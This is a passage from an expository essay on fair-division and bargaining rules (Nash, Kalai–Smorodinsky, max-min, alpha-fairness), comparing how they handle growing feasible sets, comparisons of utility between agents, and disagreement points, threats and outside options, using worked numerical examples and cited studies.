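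The objection also matters less when the agents have more to share. *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics*, a 1988 paper on fair division, reports that if two agents have equal rights to a single good, increasing the amount of the good hurts neither under Nash's rule or Kalai–Smorodinsky. For instance, with two units of the resource instead of one, both rules would give A and B (4, 1).

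Even the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can make an agent lose when the feasible set grows. Lifting the cap on B only adds possibilities, but it reduces A's utility from 2.5 to 2 because B's largest possible gain increases. Under the egalitarian solution, no agent ever loses when the feasible set grows. Kalai proved that it is the only symmetric rule with this property that also never chooses a division when another would make everyone better off and does not depend on where the utility scales place zero.

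The proof starts with the square with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (0.8, 0.8), which lies inside the feasible set for A and B. The square is symmetric, so the rule must choose (0.8, 0.8) from it. Expanding the square to the full triangle must not hurt either agent, and no other point in the triangle gives both at least 0.8, so the rule must choose (0.8, 0.8) from the triangle too. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended the result to situations in which smaller groups of agents can also cooperate. Given some other weak axioms, egalitarian solutions are again the only monotonic ones.

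Under equal gains, no agent has a reason to block an improvement, which is a good practical argument for the rule. However, the rule sometimes wastes part of the resource. With the cap on B, it chooses (0.6, 0.6) and leaves a quarter of the resource unused. Leximin gives that quarter to A, who then has 1.6. If B later becomes able to use more, A falls to 0.8, so a planner who refuses to waste anything gives A a reason to oppose B's improvement.

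### Three or more agents

With three agents, equalising fractions can be far more wasteful. In an example by Roth, the feasible set consists of (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), the disagreement point (0, 0, 0) and all lotteries over these. Each agent's largest possible gain is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution must give all three the same utility. But the third agent's utility is always the sum of the other two, so the only feasible point with equal utilities is (0, 0, 0), even though a coin toss between the first two options would give the agents expected utilities of (0.5, 0.5, 1).

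The example assumes that the third agent cannot discard utility. If it could, the solution would be (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is less absurd but still wastes half the utility the third agent could have without making the others worse off.

Roth also proved that, for three or more agents, no efficient and symmetric rule can guarantee that every agent does at least as well when the set grows and nobody's largest possible gain changes. In this example, an efficient rule must give the third agent 1, because every efficient point lies between the first two options. If the set is enlarged to include every division in which no agent has more than 1 and the total is at most 2, it becomes symmetric, so an efficient and symmetric rule must give each agent two-thirds. The third agent then loses a third of its utility, although nobody's largest possible gain has changed.

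Haruo Imai's 1983 solution gives up some monotonicity to avoid the waste. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* explains that it applies leximin to the fractions, raising the lowest as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. In Roth's example this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1). Imai's weaker monotonicity axiom protects an agent from loss only when the growth does not change the combinations of utility available to all the other agents. He also kept a limited form of Nash's independence axiom, under which removing unchosen divisions does not change the solution if every agent's maximum stays the same.

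### What the other agents give up

The most familiar objection to max-min is that it allows any loss to better-off agents for any gain, however small, to the worst-off. Suppose that A makes 1,000 units of utility per unit of resource and B makes 1. An equal split gives (500, 0.5), while max-min gives both agents about 0.999, so A loses about 499 units for B to gain about half a unit. The number of agents who lose doesn't matter either, so a million agents would each have to accept a large loss to benefit one who is slightly worse off.

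Rawls replied that his principle was not meant for such abstract possibilities. In a society with equal liberties and open competition, he expected the prospects of rich and poor to be connected, so that institutions could rarely take a great deal from one group and give almost nothing to the other. This may be a good defence of the principle for a whole society, but a hospital or a network has no such safeguard, because some patients and some connections take much more of the resource to serve.

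A planner could instead choose a high but finite alpha. With A at 1,000, even α = 2 gives about (30.7, 0.97). Compared with max-min, B gets 3% less and A gets about 30 times as much. The planner avoids the worst cases this way, but must accept that a large enough gain for A can justify a small loss for B, which max-min rules out.

Chen and Hooker's *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* surveys ways to combine equity with efficiency, including threshold-based schemes. A simple scheme could put the worst-off agent first until everyone has 0.4, then maximise the total. In the original example this gives (2.4, 0.4). The planner must then justify the threshold, because B loses its priority as soon as it reaches 0.4.

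A can also object to max-min without relying on extreme numbers. Tossing a coin for the whole resource would give A an expected utility of 2, whereas max-min gives A 0.8. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule always give each agent at least as much as they would expect from such a toss, a property Rachmilevitch calls midpoint domination. Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that only Nash's rule satisfies both this property and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Max-min also satisfies the independence axiom, so it must violate midpoint domination in some cases. Its defenders can answer that the toss leaves one agent with nothing, and that B, who would expect only 0.5 from it, has just as good a reason to refuse it.

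Max-min may also put most of the resource where it does the least good. If B made only 0.1 units of utility per unit of resource, B would receive almost 98% of it and both agents would end up with less than 0.1. As B's productivity approaches zero, so do both utilities. A cap on what B can use reduces the loss, because the filling procedure gives A the rest once B reaches the cap. Applying max-min to resources instead of utilities avoids the problem, and so does equalising fractions of potential, because both give each agent half of the resource whatever B's productivity. But neither alternative would satisfy someone who thinks that a person with a disability should get more of a resource because they need more of it to live equally well.

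Max-min gives less productive agents more of the resource, so it also gives agents a reason to understate their productivity. If B makes 1 unit per unit of resource but convinces the planner it makes only 0.5, max-min gives B 89% of the resource, and B's true utility rises from 0.8 to 0.89. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, B gains nothing from this lie, but it can gain by hiding a limit on how much it can use. If B can use only 0.6 of the resource but claims it can use all of it, the planner chooses utilities of (2, 0.5) instead of (2.5, 0.375).

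## Whether the agents' utilities can be compared

A utilitarian gives A the whole resource because A gets 4 units of utility from it and B gets only 1. This reasoning holds only if a unit of A's utility is worth about as much as a unit of B's, and the main positions differ first on whether anyone can know that. The utilitarian rule requires comparing the agents' gains, max-min requires comparing their levels, and Nash's rule requires neither. If the utilities are inferred from choices among gambles, the size of each agent's unit is arbitrary, and a planner could just as well record A's 4 as 8 or 0.5.

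### Changes of scale that leave the choice intact

The utilitarian choice survives adding a constant to any agent's utility, even a different constant b_i for each:

Σ (u_i + b_i) = Σ u_i + Σ b_i

The last sum is the same for every division, so the ranking doesn't change. Proportional fairness survives multiplying any agent's utility by a positive number a_i, because the logarithm turns the multiplication into an addition:

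Σ log(a_i u_i) = Σ log u_i + Σ log a_i

Max-min survives any increasing function φ, however curved, provided the planner applies it to every agent. The agent with the lowest utility before the change still has the lowest afterwards:

min φ(u_i) = φ(min u_i)

Finally, every alpha gives the same choice if all the utilities are multiplied by the same positive number t. When α is not 1,

Σ (t u_i)^(1−α) / (1−α) = t^(1−α) × Σ u_i^(1−α) / (1−α)

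and the factor in front is the same for every division. The case α = 1 follows from the line with logarithms.

Now suppose that the planner halves A's unit, so that A's productivity becomes 8 instead of 4, although nothing about A has changed. The table gives A's share of the resource in each case, and also for a larger unit that makes A's productivity 0.5.

| Rule | A's productivity recorded as 0.5 | Recorded as 4 | Recorded as 8 |
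|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpha = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Alpha = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alpha = 2 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Max-min | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

Doubling A's figures makes A look both more productive and better off. As before, the first effect is stronger when alpha is below 1, which raises A's share, and the second is stronger when alpha is above 1, which lowers it. The utilitarian allocation doesn't change, because A was already getting everything, but B gets everything once A's recorded productivity falls below 1.

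*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) finds a similar contrast in its measure of how much welfare a group loses when its members act selfishly. Rescaling one player's utility changes the measure if welfare is the sum of the players' utilities, but not if it is their product.

Adding a constant of 1 to A's utility alone does not change the utilitarian choice, but max-min then gives B the whole resource, since A appears to have a utility of 1 before receiving anything. At α = 1, A's share falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The Nash bargaining solution still gives A half, because the constant also raises A's fallback utility from 0 to 1 and so cancels out of A's gain.

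### What each rule needs to know

*Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) summarises which comparisons of utility each rule requires. The utilitarian sum requires comparing gains and losses, maximin requires comparing levels, and Atkinson's family, which is the alpha family, requires comparing ratios.

One can also start from what is comparable and derive which rule is allowed. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, do this for engineers who manage roads, water and power. They require the planner to prefer any outcome that every agent prefers, and to rank two outcomes using only the agents' costs in those two. The rule must then be a weighted sum if the planner can compare gains but not levels. If only levels are comparable, adding a mild equity condition leads to maximin.

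If neither comparison is possible, a dictatorship still meets the conditions, although Shilov and colleagues report that no rule does. A dictatorship follows one agent's preferences, so it does not need to compare agents, as d'Aspremont and Gevers (2001) explain in *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability*. To get an acceptable rule, the planner must let the ranking also depend on a fixed benchmark outcome. The resulting rule multiplies the agents' gains over that benchmark, possibly with weights. Nash's rule therefore avoids comparing agents with each other only by comparing each of them with a benchmark that someone has to choose.

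The other members of the alpha family need a meaningful zero as well as a common unit. As an earlier example showed, adding 1 to both agents' utilities changes the division at α = 1. The same is true at every other positive, finite alpha for which both agents get some of the resource. *Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel 2021) shows what can happen without a meaningful zero. Ann and Bob have equally miserable lives, and a planner with α = 0.5 can give each of them 1 unit or give Bob alone 3. If the planner sets zero at the lowest level that anyone could have, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the planner chooses the first. If a third option is added that would make both of them worse off by 100, zero moves down, the original options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the planner chooses the second. Anyone able to add options that nobody would want could therefore manipulate the planner's choice.

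*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a paper on traffic control, avoids this problem by scoring each agent's savings relative to a reference outcome. If the savings are in a common unit, such as currency, one can use a family of rules that includes Nash's as the logarithmic case.

### Two cars and one charger

A rule can include a comparison of utilities that nobody chose to make, as an example from engineering shows. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (Hall, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) studies drivers who charge electric cars from a limited supply. Each driver's cost has two parts: a penalty for falling short of the desired battery level, and a price for electricity that rises with total demand. A generalised Nash equilibrium, which is different from the Nash bargaining solution, is a set of charging decisions in which no driver can lower their own cost by changing only their own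 charge while staying within the supply limit. There are usually infinitely many such equilibria, so whoever runs the system has to select one.

The conventional choice is the variational equilibrium, which its supporters often call fair because all drivers face the same implicit price for the scarce supply. With two identical drivers and one unit of charge, it gives each driver 0.5. Hall and colleagues then multiply the first driver's cost by 3. The set of equilibria still runs from (0.182, 0.818) to (0.818, 0.182), because scaling a driver's cost doesn't change which charge minimizes it. But the variational equilibrium moves to about (0.659, 0.341).

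The size of the shift follows from the end points. When the supply is fully used, a driver's saving from a little more charge falls in a straight line and reaches zero at 0.818. If the first driver has u, the two savings are therefore in the ratio of 0.818 − u to u − 0.182. The common price makes them equal after the first has been tripled:

3 × (0.818 − u) = u − 0.182, so u = 0.659

Hall and colleagues also select equilibria by explicit measures of fairness. After the tripling, minimising total cost favours the first driver more than before. Maximin selects the equilibrium with the most charge for that driver, who now appears worse off. Nash's rule still gives each driver half. In the running example, larger figures for A have the opposite effect under maximin, because they are utilities, not costs.

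In their classification, Nash's rule needs no comparison between agents, the sum needs comparable gains, and maximin, alpha-fairness and Jain's index need both levels and gains to be comparable (full comparability). However, maximin needs only comparable levels, as the result in Shilov and colleagues shows. Alpha-fairness also needs a meaningful zero, which full comparability in this sense does not provide, and at α = 1 it doesn't need a common unit.

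Hall and colleagues consider maximin compelling when the information about costs is meaningful and trustworthy, and do not conclude that planners should always use the rule that compares least. A planner who relies on comparable gains should check that drivers cannot profit from misreporting, that the cost functions can represent what drivers really lose, and that there is enough evidence to set each driver's scale. The factor of 3 might reflect a driver's urgent journey, which the planner should take into account, or an exaggeration, which the planner should ignore. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) therefore treats the choice of what to compare as a claim about how well the designer knows the agents' true preferences.

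### Bargainers who know each other's prizes

Nash's solution also predicts how people will bargain, so one can test whether real bargainers ignore the units of utility. *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1979) tested this with a design that doesn't require knowing how much people value money. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning that player's own prize. If they didn't agree, neither won anything. If winning has utility 1 and not winning has utility 0, a player's expected utility is the chance of winning, regardless of the prize or the player's attitude to risk. Changing a prize therefore changes only the units of that player's utility, and Nash's solution predicts 50 tickets each.

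The players sat at separate computer terminals and exchanged typed messages with anonymous opponents. Each played four games in random order against different people. In two of the games, player 2 could hold at most 60 tickets. Some pairs knew both prizes, while in other pairs each player knew only their own. The last two columns give the average of player 1's chance minus player 2's, in percentage points.

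| Prize for player 1 | Prize for player 2 | Limit on player 2 | Both prizes known (11 pairs) | Own prize known (8 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | None | 0 | 0 |
| $1 | $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 | $3.75 | None | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 | $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

When the players knew only their own prizes, they divided the tickets almost equally, as Nash's solution predicts. When they knew both prizes, player 1, who had the smaller prize, got many more tickets. Equal expected winnings would have required a split of 75 to 25, a difference of 50 tickets. The average difference was 34.6, or a split of about 67 to 33, which gave player 1 expected winnings of 84 cents and player 2 $1.23. The bargainers therefore went roughly two-thirds of the way from an equal division of tickets to equal expected winnings.

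A second experiment casts doubt on whether the result for private prizes supports Nash. In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982), players divided chips that they could exchange for money. In some games each chip for player 2 used up as much of the supply as two chips for player 1, so player 1 could have at most 150 chips and player 2 at most 75. If units didn't matter, player 1 would get 75 chips and player 2 37.5. Players who didn't know what the other's chips were worth mostly took 50 each. Across the games, players seem to have equalised whatever both of them could see, which was chips when the values were private and something closer to money when they were not.

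Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, asked 210 people in Paris and Tokyo, most of them students, to divide 150 virtual hens in pairs within five minutes. In one treatment, each hen laid two eggs for one participant and one for the other, every egg earned the same sum, and each participant would keep 30 hens if they failed to agree. Nash's solution gives each of them 75 hens. The most common agreement gave 50 to the participant who got two eggs per hen and 100 to the other, so both earned the same. In a later experiment, Navarro and Veszteg (2025), in *On welfarism and scale invariance*, find that agreements are independent of units when the relevant information is private. In general, changing the units affected the agreements, but moving the zero of the scale made little difference.

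A defender of Nash can reply that these tests assume selfish players. Somebody who dislikes earning less than the opponent doesn't have a utility equal to their own chance of winning, and Nash's rule might predict an unequal split of the tickets if applied to their real utility. The reply is fair, but it makes the rule much harder to apply, since a planner normally has only the measurable payoffs. The experiments show that people who share a visible common measure, in this case money, tend to use it, but they don't refute Nash's rule as a standard of fairness.

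### Scaling every agent to the same maximum

A planner who wants to use a sum or max-min rule without trusting the agents' units can divide each agent's utility by the highest value that agent could reach. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives three reasons for normalising in this way. It makes these rules independent of units, it focuses on the fraction of their possible happiness that agents achieve, and in voting it resembles giving everyone one vote. Without normalisation, a sum favours the agents with the largest numbers and max-min favours those with the smallest. Normalising does not change the outcome of Nash's rule, as *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) points out.

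Normalising A and B gives both a productivity of 1. As with any identical agents, the choice of alpha then makes almost no difference.

This is because normalising doesn't avoid a comparison between the agents. It assumes one, namely that having the whole resource would be exactly as good for A as for B. As the earlier example of transplant patients showed, this can be far from true. There are also several ways to normalise, and they can disagree. Suppose that two neighbours, Mia and Tom, must choose one use for an empty plot:

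| Use | Mia's utility | Tom's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Playground | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Car park | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When each neighbour's highest figure is 1, the playground has the highest total. A planner could instead require each neighbour's figures to add up to 1, as if each had one vote to spread over the options. The planner would then divide Mia's figures by 1.6 and Tom's by 2.4, and the garden would beat the playground by 0.83 to 0.79. Tom loses because he also likes the car park, which takes up part of his vote.

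Normalising stops the simplest form of misreporting: if Tom multiplies all his figures by ten, the planner divides them by ten again. But an agent can still lie about how their options compare. With the maxima set to 1, Mia can report 0.3 for the playground instead of 0.6. The playground's total then falls to 1.3, and she gets the garden. The planner can't detect this by checking her maximum, because it is still 1.

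Agents can also lie about their maximum. Suppose a planner maximises the sum of normalised utilities and B claims it can use at most 0.99 of the resource. The planner then divides B's utility by 0.99 instead of 1, so each unit of resource adds about 1.01 to B's score and 1 to A's. The planner therefore gives B 0.99 of the resource. A could respond by claiming a slightly lower maximum, and the two could keep undercutting each other. When alpha is above 1, agents instead gain by overstating how much they can use, as B did under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

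This is one reason to prefer a rule that does not depend on the units of utility. Elokda and colleagues argue that we should expect any mechanism that gets people to report truthfully over time to be independent of scale. But scale independence is not enough to ensure honesty. Nash's rule is independent of scale, and a negotiator can still gain under it by pretending to be less averse to risk.

### When there is a common measure

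Shilov and colleagues list several obstacles to comparing costs. A planner may be unable to estimate the costs, as with the effect of irrigation on a farm's yield. The costs may be subjective, like the value of an hour's travel, or the agents may report them and have an incentive to lie. In such cases, it helps that the division doesn't depend on cost figures that nobody can justify. A planner may even want to ignore a difference that is easy to measure, such as a driver's earlier delays.

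In other cases the measure is sound, and a rule that ignores its units discards information. Suppose one flight schedule saves passenger A 40 minutes and passenger B 10, while another saves each of them 20. Both products are 400, so Nash's rule ranks the schedules equally. It would still do so if A's savings were 40 and 20 hours instead of minutes, even though the second schedule would then save A 20 fewer hours and B only 10 more minutes. Similarly, if the resource is medical treatment, proportional fairness gives A half of it whether the whole supply would add 4 years to A's life or 40.

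A change in the figures can have two causes. A's productivity may go from 4 to 8 because the planner has changed the units or because A has become twice as productive. In the usual framework, a rule unaffected by the first kind of change must also be unaffected by the second. Morreau and Weymark quote Amartya Sen making this point in 1977 about changes that affect everyone. In their example, two people can have (40, 70) or (50, 50). A planner might choose the larger total while everyone is comfortable, but give priority to the worse off if hardship halved the figures to (20, 35) and (25, 25). A rule unaffected by a common change of units cannot do this, because doubling the size of the unit also halves everyone's figures.

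Morreau and Weymark solve the problem by recording the scale along with the numbers. Nebel proposes applying the rule to quantities such as "2 utils" instead of bare numbers, just as a length is 2 metres. The planner can then convert the units without changing the decision and still respond when somebody's life gets better or worse. This removes an argument for the alpha family, whose form comes partly from requiring that a common change of units leave the ranking unchanged. It doesn't help a planner who doesn't know how A's utils compare with B's.

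Even a sound measure needs a judgement about what to measure. Ten minutes matter more to someone about to miss a connection than to someone with nothing to do. D'Aspremont and Gevers mention the view that, for dividing income without risk, consumption is the only proper measure of utility because it is the only one supported by hard evidence. A planner can defend counting minutes or years on similar grounds, as a public standard that treats people alike, without claiming that it captures everything that matters to each person.

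Planners also usually know something about how the agents' units compare. Suppose that one of A's units is worth between half and twice as much as one of B's, so that A's productivity in B's units is between 2 and 8. Max-min then gives A between 0.11 and 0.33 of the resource, and α = 2 gives A between 0.26 and 0.41. The utilitarian rule gives A everything across the whole range, so a rough comparison is enough here. If the range extended below 1, the rule could give A everything or nothing, and the planner would need a much better estimate.

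## What the agents' gains should be measured from

Nash's rule measures each agent's gain from the disagreement point instead of comparing it with the other agent's. The choice of that point can change the division as much as the choice of alpha does, and an agent may be able to influence where the point is set.

### How a fallback moves the division

Suppose that A's fallback is d_A and B's is d_B. A needs d_A/4 of the resource to match its fallback and B needs d_B, so the amount left over is

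R = 1 − d_A/4 − d_B

Suppose an amount R of the resource remains after each agent has received enough to match its fallback. If A receives y of this remainder, its gain is 4y and B's is R − y. The product 4y(R − y) is highest when y is R/2, so the Nash bargaining solution splits the remainder equally.

| Fallbacks of A and B | Needed to match them | Left over | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 1 | (2, 0.5) |
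| (2, 0) | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 | (3, 0.25) |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, 0.75) |

In terms of utility,

u_A = 2 + (d_A − 4d_B)/2

u_B = 0.5 − (d_A − 4d_B)/8

Raising an agent's fallback by one unit raises its utility by only half a unit, because the agent would have received half of the resource needed to cover the increase anyway. The solution depends on the fallbacks only through the difference between d_A and 4d_B. Fallbacks of (1, 0.25) therefore give the same division as fallbacks of zero, since each agent needs a quarter of the resource to match its fallback.

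The same formula applies to the networks studied by Yaïche and colleagues, where each connection's fallback is its guaranteed minimum rate. If two connections with guarantees of 4 and 1 share a link with a capacity of 10, they split the spare capacity of 5 equally and receive rates of 6.5 and 3.5. On a larger network, a connection receives its guaranteed rate plus the reciprocal of the total price of the links on its route, up to its peak rate.

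### Applying alpha to gains

A planner can combine the two rules by putting gains into the alpha-fair formula in place of utilities:

W = Σ (u_i − d_i)^(1−α) / (1−α)

or the sum of log(u_i − d_i) when α is 1, which gives Nash's rule. The planner again matches the fallbacks first, then applies the ordinary alpha-fair rule to the remainder. Alternatively, the planner can go on scoring whole utilities and treat the fallback only as a minimum, rejecting any division that gives an agent less. The table compares these methods when B's fallback is 0.5 and A's is zero.

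| Alpha | No fallback | Alpha applied to gains | Fallback as a minimum only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0) | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | (1, 0.75) | (2, 0.5) |
| 2 | (1.33, 0.67) | (0.67, 0.83) | (1.33, 0.67) |
| Infinity | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.8) |

When alpha applies to gains, B's fallback uses up half of the resource, so both agents' gains are half of what they would be without it. At α = 2, B gains 0.33 and A gains 0.67, yet B ends up with the higher utility, as it does at every finite alpha above about 1.41 with these fallbacks. The planner gives B priority because B has gained less, although B is already better off. As alpha goes to infinity, the gains become equal and A ends up with less than half of B's utility, even though the rule is supposed to protect the worst-off agent.

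Whether this is acceptable depends on why the planner is averse to inequality. If B's fallback is something B owns and contributes to a joint project, it is reasonable to look only at how the agents share the project's benefits. A planner worried about people living badly should score whole utilities, since B's starting with more does not make A's life any better.

Network engineers combined alpha-fairness and Nash bargaining in stages. *Generalized Nash Bargaining Solution for bandwidth allocation* (Touati, Altman and Galtier, 2006) extended Nash bargaining from linear to general concave utilities, in a framework that also covers other fairness criteria. *Fairness in Non-convex Systems* (Touati, Kameda and Inoie) applies the alpha family to utilities and treats Nash's solution as the case α = 1, which is correct when the agents' fallback utilities are zero.

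*Generalized α-fair resource allocation in wireless networks* (Altman, Avrachenkov and Garnaev, 2008) studies how a base station divides its transmission power among mobile users. It applies alpha-fairness to several measures of what a user gets from the power, including the signal-to-noise ratio and that ratio plus 1. Adding 1 is equivalent to measuring each user's gain from −1 instead of zero. At α = 1, the plain ratio gives every user the same power, while the shifted ratio maximises the total capacity of the channels, because a channel's capacity is the logarithm of 1 plus its signal-to-noise ratio. The shift can also leave a user with no power, as happens to the user with the weakest channel in a five-user example with α = 0.5. Under the plain ratio, every user gets some power at any positive alpha. As alpha tends to infinity, the two measures lead to the same allocation.

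### Zero, the status quo and an equal split

Measuring gains from zero is natural when nobody has a claim to the resource and it is useless until the agents divide it, but less natural when the agents already have something. In the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, Kıbrıs takes the status quo as the disagreement outcome, so if the talks fail, the candidate keeps its current tariff and stays out of the Union.

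Measuring gains from the status quo ensures that no agent loses from a reform, which helps when people have made plans around what they have. It also preserves any unfairness in the existing arrangement. If A holds half of the resource only because it arrived first, the fallbacks are (2, 0) and the division is (3, 0.25), so A keeps its half and gets half of the rest. If A had taken the whole resource, no change could benefit both agents, and the rule would leave B with nothing at every alpha.

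Measuring gains from an equal split of the resource would remove that advantage. For A and B, an equal split is already on the Pareto frontier, so there is nothing left to gain and the rule returns (2, 0.5) whatever alpha is. Using an equal split as the baseline makes more difference when there are several goods. If Jones and Smith each get six of each kind of fruit, both get 600 milligrams of the vitamin. The product of their gains from there is highest when Jones has nine grapefruit and Smith has everything else, which gives Jones 900 milligrams and Smith 750. When gains are measured from zero, Nash's rule gives Jones all the grapefruit, so Jones gets 1,200 milligrams and Smith gets 600.

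When the starting point is zero, Smith therefore gains nothing from the exchange, but is no worse off than under the equal split. This is an instance of midpoint domination, which *Lower Bounds for the Fair Resource Allocation Problem* (2018) describes as a well-known lower bound for proportional fairness. Using the equal split as the starting point also gives Smith a claim to part of the improvement. Smith could say that the exchange needs both of them, and that the half of the avocados that Smith takes over was Jones's to trade only because of the equal split. Jones could answer that it is wasteful to give up 300 milligrams so that Smith can have 150.

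Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, considers problems with no given disagreement outcome, where the rule determines both the starting point and the solution. The only such rule that satisfies extended versions of Nash's axioms selects the two points that maximize the product of the agents' gains from one to the other. For A and B, these are (0, 0) and (2, 0.5), because leaving the resource unused gives both agents nothing. This removes the need for a separate judgement about fallbacks, but the starting point depends on which bad outcomes count as possible.

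### The outcome of uncooperative play

Agents who can't agree may still use the resource, each taking what it can. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In *Nash equilibrium based fairness*, Kameda, Altman and colleagues (2012) propose starting from this equilibrium, which they regard as fair because it comes from competition without cartels or other coalitions. It is usually inefficient, so they look for an efficient division that makes everyone better off, particularly one that keeps the agents' utilities in the same proportions.

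Suppose that A and B scramble for the resource. A captures 0.3 of it, B captures 0.2, and they waste the other half. Their utilities are then 1.2 and 0.2. Nash's rule splits the wasted half equally, which gives utilities of (2.2, 0.45). Dividing the whole resource in the proportions they captured, three-fifths to A and two-fifths to B, doubles both utilities, to (2.4, 0.4).

A series of partial agreements can produce the same proportions. In the approach of József Sákovics and a co-author, the disagreement point depends on what is still in dispute. A and B could first agree that each will have at least what the scramble would give it, which leaves half a unit in dispute. If a scramble for that half would go the same way, A would get another 0.15 and B another 0.1, so they agree on those amounts and a quarter remains. If they continue this way, the amounts add up to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B,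 and the utilities are again (2.4, 0.4).

The argument that open competition is fair is strongest when the agents compete on equal terms. A's larger share might come from a faster connection or a willingness to push harder, and neither is obviously a reason to give A more once the agents cooperate. An agent who expects gains to be measured from the outcome of open competition also has a reason to compete harder.

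### Threats

Nash extended his theory to agents who choose their own threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Each agent first commits to an action it will carry out if the talks fail. The utilities that would result from the two actions become the disagreement point for the Nash bargaining solution.

The formulas show that a larger d_A − 4d_B raises u_A and lowers u_B, so A wants threats that make it as large as possible and B wants threats that make it as small as possible. A will therefore give up as many as 4 units of its own fallback to lower B's by 1, since it expects never to carry out the threat.

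Suppose A's fallback is 1 and B's is 0.25 if neither agent makes a threat. A can threaten an action that would lower A's payoff by 0.5 and B's by 0.25. B can threaten one that would lower A's payoff by 0.8 and B's by 0.05.

| Who threatens | Fallbacks | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0.5) |
| A only | (0.5, 0) | (2.25, 0.44) |
| B only | (0.2, 0.2) | (1.7, 0.58) |
| Both | (−0.3, −0.05) | (1.95, 0.51) |

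Each agent does better by threatening, whatever the other does. When both threaten, the division is almost the same as when neither does, but a breakdown would now leave them both worse off than having nothing. The theory assumes that agents are bound by their threats. If they could back out when the talks failed, neither would want to carry out a threat that hurts itself, and the other would have no reason to give way.

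This is a plausible prediction for some disputes but a poor basis for a moral rule. A gets the extra 0.25 units only because A can do damage, not because A needs more, contributes more or benefits B. A rule that rewards this ability also encourages agents to acquire it, and the resources they put into weapons, lawsuits or sabotage are lost even if nobody carries out a threat.

The fact that agents will reject anything worth less than their fallback justifies only a minimum for each agent. Kıbrıs treats this minimum as desirable both for predicting agreements and for recommending them. If B's fallback is 0.5, B has no reason to reject (2, 0.5), so the threat of rejection doesn't explain why B should receive 0.75. The usual reply is that a rule that ignores fallbacks will fail in practice, but this doesn't apply where the agents' consent isn't needed, as when a hospital allocates beds or an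 operator sets the rates on its own network.

A planner who does need consent can still be selective about what counts as a fallback. One option is to use what each agent would have if the others left it alone. In the example this might be (1, 0.25), which excludes the costs that the agents threaten to impose on each other. If the planner cannot prevent the threats, B may have to concede something to A to avoid harm. That would be a prudent reason to accept the settlement, but it would not make the settlement fair.

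### Income during a deadlock and outside options

The kind of fallback matters even for agents who bargain freely. A worker on strike may receive strike pay while the dispute lasts, and may also have a job offer elsewhere that they can accept only by abandoning the talks. These fallbacks have different effects in the alternating-offers model, where each round of delay multiplies the value of a settlement by δ.

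Take income during a deadlock first. Suppose that B receives a steady income while the talks continue, worth 0.5 in total if they never end. By waiting one round, B collects (1 − δ) × 0.5 and can then propose a division that gives it some utility p. Waiting is therefore worth

(1 − δ) × 0.5 + δp = 0.5 + δ(p − 0.5)

Delay reduces only the part of B's utility above 0.5, so A and B are in effect bargaining over the half of the resource that remains after B gets enough to match its income. As δ approaches 1, they split that half equally. Their utilities are then (1, 0.75), which is the Nash bargaining solution with fallbacks of (0, 0.5).

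Now suppose B has no income during the talks but can leave at any time for something worth w. If w is 0.3, a threat to leave isn't credible, because B can get about 0.5 by continuing to bargain. A can ignore the threat, and the division remains (2, 0.5). If w is 0.7, A has to offer 0.7 to keep B from leaving but has no reason to offer more.

| Value to B | As income during a deadlock | As an outside option |
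|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (1.4, 0.65) | (2, 0.5) |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.75) | (2, 0.5) |
| 0.7 | (0.6, 0.85) | (1.2, 0.7) |

An outside option therefore works as a minimum. The last column contains exactly the divisions a planner would choose by applying α = 1 to whole utilities and rejecting any division that gives B less than w. This weakens the claim that a realistic rule must measure gains from what the agents could get elsewhere.

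The right disagreement point also depends on why the agents want to settle. Binmore and colleagues compared two motives, impatience and the risk of a breakdown, and concluded that Nash's solution is a good approximation only if the disagreement point fits the motive. If the agents are impatient, the disagreement point is what they would receive while they went on disagreeing. If they want to settle because the talks might collapse against their wishes, it is what they would have after the collapse. In that second case, a job elsewhere would count as B's disagreement point, because B might end up in it without having chosen to leave.

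In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) criticise economists for naively using outside options as disagreement payoffs. Their experiment compared that method with the strategic prediction that an outside option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would otherwise take it. If B's option is worth 0.3, for example, B is predicted to get 0.65 under the first method and 0.5 under the second. The strategic prediction performed well.

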